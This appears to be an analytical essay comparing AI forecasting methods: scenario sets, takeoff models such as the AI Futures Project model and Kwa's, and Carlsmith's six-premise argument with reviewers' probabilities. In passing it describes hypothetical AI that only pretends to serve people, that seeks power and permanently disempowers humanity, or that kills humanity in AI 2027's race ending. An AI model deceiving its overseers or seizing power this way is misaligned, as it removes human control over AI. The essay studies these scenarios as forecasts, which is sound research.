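| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on AI development |

The team dropped a variable for sudden takeoff, a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, because it thought the main effect would be a higher chance of misalignment. The set can therefore miss disagreements about takeoff speed. Two people who agree that AI will triple the speed of research could give the same answers to all nine questions, even if one expects the takeoff that follows to last a month and the other expects ten years.

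The team then struck out four groups of combinations:

- no scalable alignment in a world without automated AI research, where alignment would matter less;
- a clear front-runner alongside a narrow American lead and no multilateral agreement;
- powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse;
- an escalating rivalry without automated AI research, since governments would have less to race for.

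Together these exclusions cut the 512 combinations to 210. The team left out open-weight models without misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, though it considers such scenarios plausible. Readers can catch mistakes in the rules only because the team published its steps. The code for the open-weight exclusion removes open-weight models whose guardrails fail, the opposite of what the team intended, and the explanation of another exclusion reverses the definition of a narrow lead.

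Özcan and colleagues used their judgement to group similar combinations, out of 210, into ten storylines, which they revised into five scenarios with two endings each. They summarise the scenarios with two variables, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of AI development, but say each scenario's position on these axes is approximate. The table condenses the assumptions and endings in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*.

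| Scenario | Stated assumptions | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | More computing power brings little improvement; agents fail at long tasks; adoption takes years; funding dries up | *A bright winter*: modest AI becomes cheap and useful. *Decentralised mayhem*: hackers strip the safeguards from an open model |
| Big AI | Agents are capable but need supervision; access to computing power decides who leads; open models face restrictions; a few American firms dominate | *The agent economy*: European and open models keep some competition alive. *Silicon blackmail*: five firms become too important to challenge |
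| Diplomacy | AI speeds up its own improvement; alignment proves hard; a crisis prompts cooperation; public concern moves governments | *Licensed utopia*: a treaty lets a few licensed firms build advanced AI. *Unstable pause*: alignment lags and great-power competition wears down the pause |
| Arms race | Governments treat AI as a military asset; rivals race to catch up; nobody can verify what others are doing; chips become a weapon | *Hot war*: China invades Taiwan. *Multipolar world*: a nuclear standoff ends in an uneasy truce |
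| Take-off | AI takes over its own development; huge investments pay off; governments back national champions; the race overrides safety | *The cognitive revolution*: AI brings abundance and helps to govern. *Loss of control*: AI only pretends to serve people |

The two endings of a scenario share a history until an event separates them. In Plateau, that event is a giant training run in 2027, which disappoints in one ending and succeeds in the other. In Arms race, it is China's choice between invading and blockading Taiwan. A reader who finds only one of the endings believable can name the event that makes the difference.

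The team consulted about 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and excluded people with direct ties to industry. The experts commented on drafts, answered questions about their own fields and joined discussions. The team considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it. Unlike a Delphi survey, the process could preserve a disagreement by giving each side its own ending. The first version of Arms race led to acute conflict. The team added the long standoff after experts suggested that governments might act more cautiously. The named experts include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, but not the sceptics LeCun, Marcus, Narayanan or Kapoor.

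The team also gave each scenario yearly figures, which it describes as illustrations. One is a score on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research skills on which a strong reference solution scores 1. Take-off, the fastest scenario, starts with a score of 1.21 at the end of 2025, which was also the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus.

### The OECD's set

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI improves. The paper does not represent the OECD's official view. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but not reliably. If progress slows, AI can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If progress continues, it can do many professional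 computer tasks that take people a month. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at mental work, while robots still mostly lag behind.

Each scenario has two variants, such as "forgetful AI" and "digital-only AI", scored from 1 to 5 on abilities including language, creativity and physical manipulation. Forecasters can therefore disagree about which abilities will improve as well as the overall pace. Hobbs and colleagues could not rule out any of the four scenarios using evidence up to October 2025, and they assigned no probabilities.

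The OECD's set is better for isolating a dispute about capabilities, because politics does not change from one scenario to the next. But a forecaster who thinks the main danger is a race between the United States and China cannot use it to express that view. She can use the Centre for Future Generations' set, but only if she also expects AI research to be automated, because the team excluded scenarios with a race but no automation. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* combines the two approaches. Its five scenarios fall under three capability trajectories (slowed, continued and taken off), and scenarios within a trajectory differ in uncertain factors such as adoption and global cooperation.

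### One detailed story

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors released in April 2025, is a single story, told largely month by month. A fictional American company automates programming and then AI research, China steals one of its models, and superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. In one ending the race continues and AI kills humanity, and in the other the company slows down and regains control of its systems. The group also published calculations to support its dates.

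One objection to detailed scenarios is that every added detail makes a scenario less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Readers can easily judge a detailed scenario to be more likely instead, because details make it vivid and vivid scenarios are easier to believe.

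The 11% is the chance of one exact path. Other paths may also lead to a fast takeoff, so a fast takeoff can be much more likely than any single path to it. Earlier steps may also make later ones more likely. If each step is 95% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole path has a 60% chance.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors reply that critics of a concrete story have to say which step they reject, and they offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. If one forecaster gives each of ten steps 80%, the total is about 11%. A critic who agrees on nine steps but gives the tenth only 10% gets 0.8⁹ × 0.1, or about 1.3%, and comparing the two lists shows where they disagree. This is a good defence of writing the story, and the dates also let later readers grade it, but it doesn't make the story more probable. A critic who rejects a step also has to invent the rest of the future herself,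 whereas a set of scenarios may already contain the alternative she has in mind.

A story can also supply variables for a set of scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' team drew on Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for variables such as the availability of computing power and competition between organisations.

### Putting weights on the scenarios

Forecasters who share a set of scenarios can give each one a probability and see whether differences in those probabilities explain their disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked about three scenarios for the end of 2030 as part of a survey of 339 experts. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks, and the moderate scenario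 lies in between. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) pointed out that the survey asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for the world, which is slightly different from asking how likely each scenario is. Suppose one expert is sure that the evidence will be mixed and that 23% of panelists will call progress rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both answer 23%, although the first sees no chance that everyone will call progress rapid. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a more accurate wording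 of the result, in which the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. An advantage of asking about a future vote is that it settles the question without an exact definition of "rapid".

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and forecast the economy under each. The average of a respondent's forecasts, weighted by these probabilities, is the overall forecast their answers imply.

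Two people can disagree about the economy because they assign different probabilities to the scenarios or because they expect different things to happen within them. Economists on average gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress. Under rapid progress, they forecast annual growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050, but their answers varied much more than their overall forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do. If so, most of their disagreement about the economy would remain even if they agreed on the pace of AI progress.

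The same method also applies to catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow, and a 1% chance if progress is rapid. Anyone who accepts both estimates, and thinks the risk under moderate progress lies between them, must put the overall risk between 0.08% and 1%, however likely they think each scenario is. Someone who puts it at 5% must disagree about the risk in at least one scenario.

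A scenario tied to 2030 fits poorly with the views of a forecaster who expects rapid progress in 2033. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also forecast when the rapid scenario would arrive.

### Counting scenarios

The share of scenarios that include an outcome depends on how people built the set, so it is not a probability. Take-off is one of the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios (20%), and accelerating progress is one of the OECD's four (25%). Automated AI research, a closely related event, appears in 168 of the 210 combinations left by the Centre's exclusions (80%). That share is so high because two of the four exclusions remove only combinations without automated research. Splitting one scenario into two would also change the shares, without making any outcome more or less likely.

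Climate scientists face a similar problem with ensembles, in which many models simulate the same rise in greenhouse gases. If 30 of 40 models show more than 3°C of warming, that alone doesn't make the chance of such warming 75%, because research centres contribute whatever models they have, and some models share code and therefore errors. A centre that submitted ten near-copies of its model would change the share while adding almost no evidence. For its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used observed warming and other evidence to narrow the models' range, because some of the newest models simulated too much warming. People who write AI scenarios have no record of past takeoffs to use in the same way.

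AI scenarios can share errors too, because the same people work on several of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland advised the Centre for Future Generations, as did Hobbs and Docherty. The Centre's team also used projections from *AI 2027* for its figures on computing power. All three projects include very rapid progress, but because of these links, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. The range of outcomes in a set of scenarios is more useful than the share of scenarios with each outcome, since the range shows which futures the builders took seriously, but the true range of possibilities may be wider.

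### Missing variables

A set of scenarios can be too narrow because its builders left out a variable. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) makes this criticism of gradual disempowerment scenarios. In these scenarios, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without AI suddenly seizing power.

Jedlička examines two such accounts, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that in both, each harmful change reinforces the next and almost nobody organises to stop it. As counterexamples, he cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who have gone on strike over AI. He also objects that the accounts treat the world as largely uniform, although the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions and may adopt AI at different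 speeds.

The criticism shows that the accounts leave out plausible futures. Jedlička also claims that gradual disempowerment is unlikely, but the criticism does not show this. He concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider a revolt and expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it. The two sides therefore disagree about how strong resistance would be as well. Adding a variable would make that disagreement visible but would not settle it.

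Adding a fourth variable, public resistance, to the earlier cross-impact example shows how much an omission can matter. Automated research makes resistance strong (+2), and human-led research makes it weak (−2). Strong resistance adds 2 to the total for a signed agreement, and the new variable has no other effects. In the race, that total rises from −1 to +1, so the race with an agreement replaces the race without one. Checking the sums in the original table would not have revealed this change.

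The Centre for Future Generations team's longer list included a similar variable, public backlash, defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress. The team left it out of the final nine because it would act through other developments, such as a multilateral agreement. Public concern is still a stated assumption in the Diplomacy scenario, where it pushes governments to cooperate. The other four scenarios have no stated assumption about public concern, so a critic who expects a takeoff to provoke mass resistance has no specific premise in them to challenge.

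## Takeoff models that several forecasters can fill in

A takeoff model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about AI research into dates. Two forecasters who accept the same equations can each enter their own numbers, called parameters, and compare the results. If one gets a takeoff of one year and the other gets ten, they can swap parameters one at a time to find which ones account for the difference. Because the model calculates the length of takeoff, it can reveal a disagreement between these forecasters that the Centre for Future Generations' nine variables may not.

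### A toy model

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed amount of computing power. Better software can do more of the research that improves software, which speeds progress up. But improvements also become harder to find as the easy ones run out. One parameter, r, can stand for the balance between these two effects:

percentage growth rate of S = k × S^(r − 1)

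The constant k sets the starting pace. If r is 1, the effects cancel out and S doubles at regular intervals. For any r, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1.

Suppose two forecasters agree that the first doubling will take 6 months, but one thinks r is 1.2 and the other thinks it is 0.8. The table gives the total number of months each expects to wait.

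| Doublings of S | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 12 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 15.8 | 18 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 23.2 | 30 | 40.4 |
| 10 | 34.8 | 60 | 121 |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. The first forecaster expects this within three years, and the second expects it in about ten. Yet their predicted dates for the second doubling are less than two months apart, and nobody can measure software progress precisely enough to tell at that point which forecast is right. The difference is obvious by the fifth doubling, but if the first forecaster is right, the next five will take less than a year.

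At r = 1.2, an infinite number of doublings would take only about 46 months. The equation must therefore fail at some point, so serious models include a limit on how good software can get.

Forecasters who compare values of r should check that they define r the same way. In the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Doublings speed up above r = 1 in both that model and the toy model, but at r = 1.56 each doubling is 22% shorter than the last in the *AI 2027* model and 32% shorter in the toy model.

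### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the first widely used model of this kind in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The research organisation Epoch AI wrote the code and built a website where visitors can enter their own parameters. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also by Epoch AI, describes the website.

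Davidson's central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A forecaster first estimates how much effective compute it would take to train AGI. Davidson based his estimate on comparisons with the human brain, following an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra. The forecaster then estimates the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the amount needed for all of them.

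This gap strongly affects how long takeoff lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that effective compute grows tenfold each year. AI would then go from 20% to full automation in two years if the gap is a factor of 100, and in four years if it is a factor of 10,000. Feedback shortens both periods. As AI takes over tasks in software and hardware research, the research speeds up, effective compute grows faster, and AI can take over more tasks.

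With Davidson's own parameters, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating the model to reflect this moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI that also covers the wider economy, gives 2034 with its median parameters. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims that their model describes the period after full automation well, which is a serious gap for anyone mainly interested in the speed of takeoff.

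### The AI Futures Project's model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner released a model that covers this later period. It uses the trend in METR's time horizon, a measure of AI performance, instead of the comparison with the brain. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need.

The inputs include the leading AI company's computing power and staff in each future year, the current time horizon, and how fast that horizon is growing. A forecaster also has to choose the horizon at which AI could take over all of a company's coding. The AI Futures Project says data support only some of the parameter values and the rest are intuitive guesses.

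The model then runs in a loop:

1. Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do.
2. Human and AI coding labour, together with computing power for experiments, determines how many experiments the company can run.
3. The number of experiments multiplied by "research taste", the skill of choosing and learning from experiments, gives the research effort.
4. Research effort improves software efficiency, by an amount that depends on how hard new improvements are to find.
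5. Better software raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

Two things limit the second step. A hundred times as much coding labour is only about ten times as useful, because people and programs working in parallel interfere with each other. Adding coders also doesn't increase the company's limited supply of chips for experiments.

The main outputs are the dates of certain milestones. One is an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which also has the research taste of the best human and so makes all human researchers obsolete. A third is superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional at virtually all mental tasks.

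Once AI does all the research, the speed of takeoff depends heavily on research taste. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let β measure how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take

2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the last. With Lifland's median values, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before and the feedback cannot sustain its own acceleration. But he is unsure of these values. When the computer draws parameters at random from the ranges he considers plausible, doublings get faster in 38% of the runs.

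Takeoff can still be quick in the other runs because the company keeps buying chips. Lifland's parameters give a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his personal forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

### Why Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree

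Kokotajlo and Lifland built the model together but get different dates from it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Both medians had moved earlier since December, largely because AI coding had improved faster than they expected.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
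| Median for an automated coder, December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Median for an automated coder, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Time for the horizon to double, April 2026 | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| 80% horizon an automated coder needs | 1 year (3 years in December) | 125 years (December) |

The April update doesn't break down the two-year gap, but rough arithmetic suggests that the required horizon is the most important difference between their parameters. Getting from a horizon of one hour to one of a working year (about 2,000 hours) takes 11 doublings, so Lifland's slower doubling time adds only five or six months. Getting from one year to 125 years takes another seven doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, these would add 31 months, which is more than the whole gap. The real effect is smaller because both men expect later doublings to come faster, but it still looks larger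 than the effect of the slower doubling time.

New measurements of AI systems will not easily settle that difference, because the two forecasters can agree on today's time horizon and still disagree about what a one-year horizon would mean inside an AI company. Kokotajlo has wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years.

Some of the gap also came from outside the model. In December, Lifland's parameters alone put the automated coder in late 2030, but he moved his personal median to 2032 to allow for a possible shortage of training data and for unnoticed mistakes in the model. Kokotajlo left his median where the model put it. Lifland's adjustment therefore accounted for over half of the gap, which was more than two years at that time.

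Other people can use the milestones without adopting either man's numbers. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another forecaster first placed himself between the two. After looking at his numbers more closely, he decided he was close to Lifland on both the automated coder and the later milestone of AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast timelines had become slightly shorter. The model now had two more ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had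 seen the output of a simplified version before he set some of his values.

A commenter on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, pointed out, however, that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were no closer together even though Kokotajlo's date for expert-level AI was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

### Criticism of the *AI 2027* timelines model

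The group's earlier model, which accompanied *AI 2027*, attracted much more criticism. Its forecasters had to estimate how likely the time horizon was to keep doubling at a steady rate (exponential growth) or to double faster and faster (superexponential growth). In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland gave each possibility 45% and left 10% for a slowdown. His colleague Nikola Jurkovic gave 50% to exponential growth, 40% to superexponential growth and 10% to a slowdown.

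They had two reasons to take superexponential growth seriously. An AI that can plan a month's work may need little extra skill to plan two months' work. The horizon had also doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–2025, compared with every 7 months over 2019–2025, though only a few data points supported the faster figure.

In a long 2025 critique, the blogger titotal objected that the forecasters had chosen the shape of the curve by hand, and that this choice made the results insensitive to data. Under superexponential growth, even a large error in the measured starting point changes the forecast date relatively little. Suppose the next doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time. A target ten doublings away is then 29 months off. If today's systems were a thousand times worse, the target would be 20 doublings away but would take only 40 months to reach. If every doubling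 took 4.5 months, the same error would increase the wait from 45 months to 90.

The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, and the December 2025 model replaced the old one. With Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth, the old model had put a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder, in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project traced the difference of about five years to four changes:

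| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments now need computing power | 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

The first change corrected mistakes in the old model. That model ignored that software improvements get harder to find, so a lasting doubling of research speed would have doubled the rate of progress forever. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime. The group says its views changed more because of these and other improvements to the model than because of new evidence.

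This history is embarrassing for a widely read forecast, though a less explicit forecast could have contained the same mistakes without anyone finding them. Lifland had also distrusted the old model. When the group published it, his personal median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. The story has an earlier date because Kokotajlo's median was similar to the scenario's overall timeline when they began writing, as Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

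The shape of the curve is still a matter of judgement in the new model, but a critic can now change it with one parameter and see the result. The parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. METR (2026) warns that the results are highly sensitive to this parameter and that there is little data on it. Changing it can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In December, Kokotajlo found that switching to steady doublings delayed his own date by five years, to 2034, or by only about one year if he also assumed that horizons would keep doubling every four months.

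### How strong the feedback already is

The August update makes it easier to compare views about how much AI is already speeding up AI research. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. In a simplified version of the model, the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder:

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

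Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. An automated coder would then arrive in about May 2028, counting from August 2026.

Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. A METR trial found that early-2025 tools slowed programmers down. METR later found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but it thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, employees' answers averaged 4. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, which includes tasks that AI speeds up less than coding.

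If today's uplift is 1.04 and Kokotajlo's other estimates are right, the wait is 44 months and the automated coder arrives in 2030. If Anthropic's employees are right and the excess doubles every 3.5 months, the wait is 9 months. Measuring uplift well could greatly reduce the rest of the disagreement about dates, but doing so is getting harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run several AI agents at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes.

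Anthropic's surveys also suggest rapid growth, from an uplift of 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo argues that employees probably exaggerate, but that consistent exaggeration would not change the growth rate much. This is a fair point, but the two surveys are not directly comparable. The 1.25 figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from changes in who answered and how the company averaged their answers.

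Even a reliable figure for uplift would not settle whether the feedback can sustain itself. The two forecasters in the toy model example could agree that uplift is 2 today and still disagree about r, which describes how the feedback will change as software improves. In the AI Futures Project's model, faster coding also matters less as experiments run short of computing power, so whether the feedback can sustain itself depends mainly on research taste.

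Evidence about research taste is scarce. Halstead cites preliminary, then unpublished results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research problems with checkable answers. Researchers can rarely check a choice of research direction as easily. After seeing the group's work, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, on a scale based on differences between human researchers. Halstead chose 2.69. Kokotajlo stayed at 3, so he and Lifland still disagree about one of the parameters that matter most for takeoff.

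### Disagreements about the equations

Some disagreements that seem to require new equations can be expressed by changing a model's settings. In comments on the December model, hosted by the AI Futures Project, a physicist objected that an infinite time horizon makes no sense because any real system is finite. He expected steady doublings to continue and thought that an 80% horizon of about one month might already be enough for a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo believes that a system better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must eventually bend upwards. But he replied that the physicist's view was reasonable and that the model could express it. The physicist only had to choose steady doublings and lower the required horizon.

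Other disagreements cannot be expressed by changing the model's parameters. Until August 2026, the model assumed that a company could use a software improvement as soon as it found one, but in reality the company first has to train a new AI system, which takes time. A critic who thought that retraining would slow takeoff had no parameter for it. She could have lowered the estimate for research taste to get a slower takeoff, but that estimate would not have reflected what she believed. The group has since added training runs to the model, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

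A critic with a more basic objection may need to build another model. Thomas Kwa did this in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). By his count the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, while his has 8. He left out time horizons and does not treat research taste as a separate skill. His equation for the growth of software is

rate of change of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

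where L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ show how much extra labour and computing power help, and β again measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Humans work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so they can put more effort into each one. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and if AI does 99%, it gets 100 times as much.

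In Kwa's model, f approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a few human tasks always hold research back. In the AI Futures Project's model, the corresponding curve for coding would level off at 105% by default, so AI eventually does all of it. A forecaster who expects full automation cannot express that view by changing the eight parameters in Kwa's model. His model also produces superexponential growth in capabilities only if labour or computing power grows superexponentially.

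Despite these differences, Kwa's median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. He concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification, and that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The second claim is too strong for a model he built in about 15 hours with parameters he calls educated guesses. Both models also assume that more computing power and better algorithms will keep producing AI that can do more research. Someone who thinks, as LeCun does, that current methods lack something essential would reject that assumption, and so would learn little from the models' agreement.

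Comparing models can also show that a disagreement about equations hardly matters. In Kwa's model, unlimited computing power would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers. Lifland finds this implausible and uses an equation that prevents it. Kwa replies that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant period, so the choice of equation has little effect on his results.

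Forecasters can allow for doubts about the equations by adjusting the results. Halstead did not trust the August model to rule out unknown delays, so he put a 25% chance on takeoff having a minimum length of six months. He also capped takeoff length in some runs because the model leaves out faster chip production. These adjustments are explicit, but they are judgements about how wrong the equations might be, and a critic cannot trace them to a cause inside the model.

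Kokotajlo thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about parameter values. Epoch AI similarly describes GATE's predictions as conditional on the model's equations as well as its parameters, and recommends the model mainly for studying broad patterns. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test influential takeoff models by challenging their core assumptions and comparing their predictions with what happens. So far, bloggers, commenters and researchers at organisations such as METR have done much of this work.

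## Mapping the reasons behind each forecast

Forecasters who agree on when a takeoff will come and how long it will last can still disagree about whether it will end in catastrophe. To find out why, they can each break their forecast into premises, give every premise a probability, and compare their lists.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, did this for one kind of catastrophe in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He focused on AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and base those plans on a picture of the world accurate enough to show what power over people would make possible. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware) and worries that they would seek power because it helps with almost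 any objective.

The argument has six premises, all about the period before 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | AI progress may take longer |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan may do most of the work |
| 3. Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than systems that don't but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training may remove most of the tendency, and tests may reveal the rest |
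| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may come first and prompt a response |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | People may contain the damage |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The future such systems create might be a good one |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith can multiply them:

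0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%, though he had never put much weight on the exact figure. Entering low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied with his mood between 1% and 10%. He published the numbers mainly so that people who disagreed with him could say where they disagreed.

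No premise mentions the speed of takeoff. Carlsmith thinks a rapid takeoff would leave people less time to learn from failures, so a disagreement about speed will mostly lead forecasters to give different probabilities for premises 4 and 5.

### Where the reviewers part

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities and published 12 of the reviews. The table leaves out two of them, because Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute merged some of the premises and an anonymous academic skipped one. The last row gives the median answers from a group of superforecasters who answered the same questions in 2023. The reviewers gave their overall estimates separately, so a reviewer's overall estimate might not equal the product of their six answers.

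| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
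| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Take Lifland and Wallace, a philosopher. Wallace gave no number for premise 6, so only the first five can be compared. Multiplied together, they give 31.6% for Lifland and 1.7% for Wallace, about 18.5 times less. Dividing Lifland's answer to each premise by Wallace's shows where the gap comes from:

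6.5 × 1.13 × 2.5 × 0.95 × 1.07 ≈ 18.5

Lifland and Wallace disagree by far the most about whether APS systems will be possible by 2070, where their probabilities differ by a factor of 6.5. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add instead of multiplying, this accounts for 64% of the gap between their overall forecasts. Another 31% comes from their disagreement about how hard it is to build safe systems. Wallace suspects that nobody will build APS systems without also learning a lot about how their goals work. If both men became certain that APS systems would be possible by 2070, Lifland's overall forecast would rise to 49% and Wallace's to 17%, a ratio of less than three.

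Forecasters can also give the same total while disagreeing about the premises, and a survey that asked only for totals would miss this. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both gave 2%. Wallace doubts that APS systems will arrive in time but thinks they would almost certainly do great damage if the earlier premises held. The engineer thinks they will almost certainly arrive in time but expects people to heed the warning signs and prevent large failures. If AI progressed so fast that premise 1 became certain, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17%, while the engineer's would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%.

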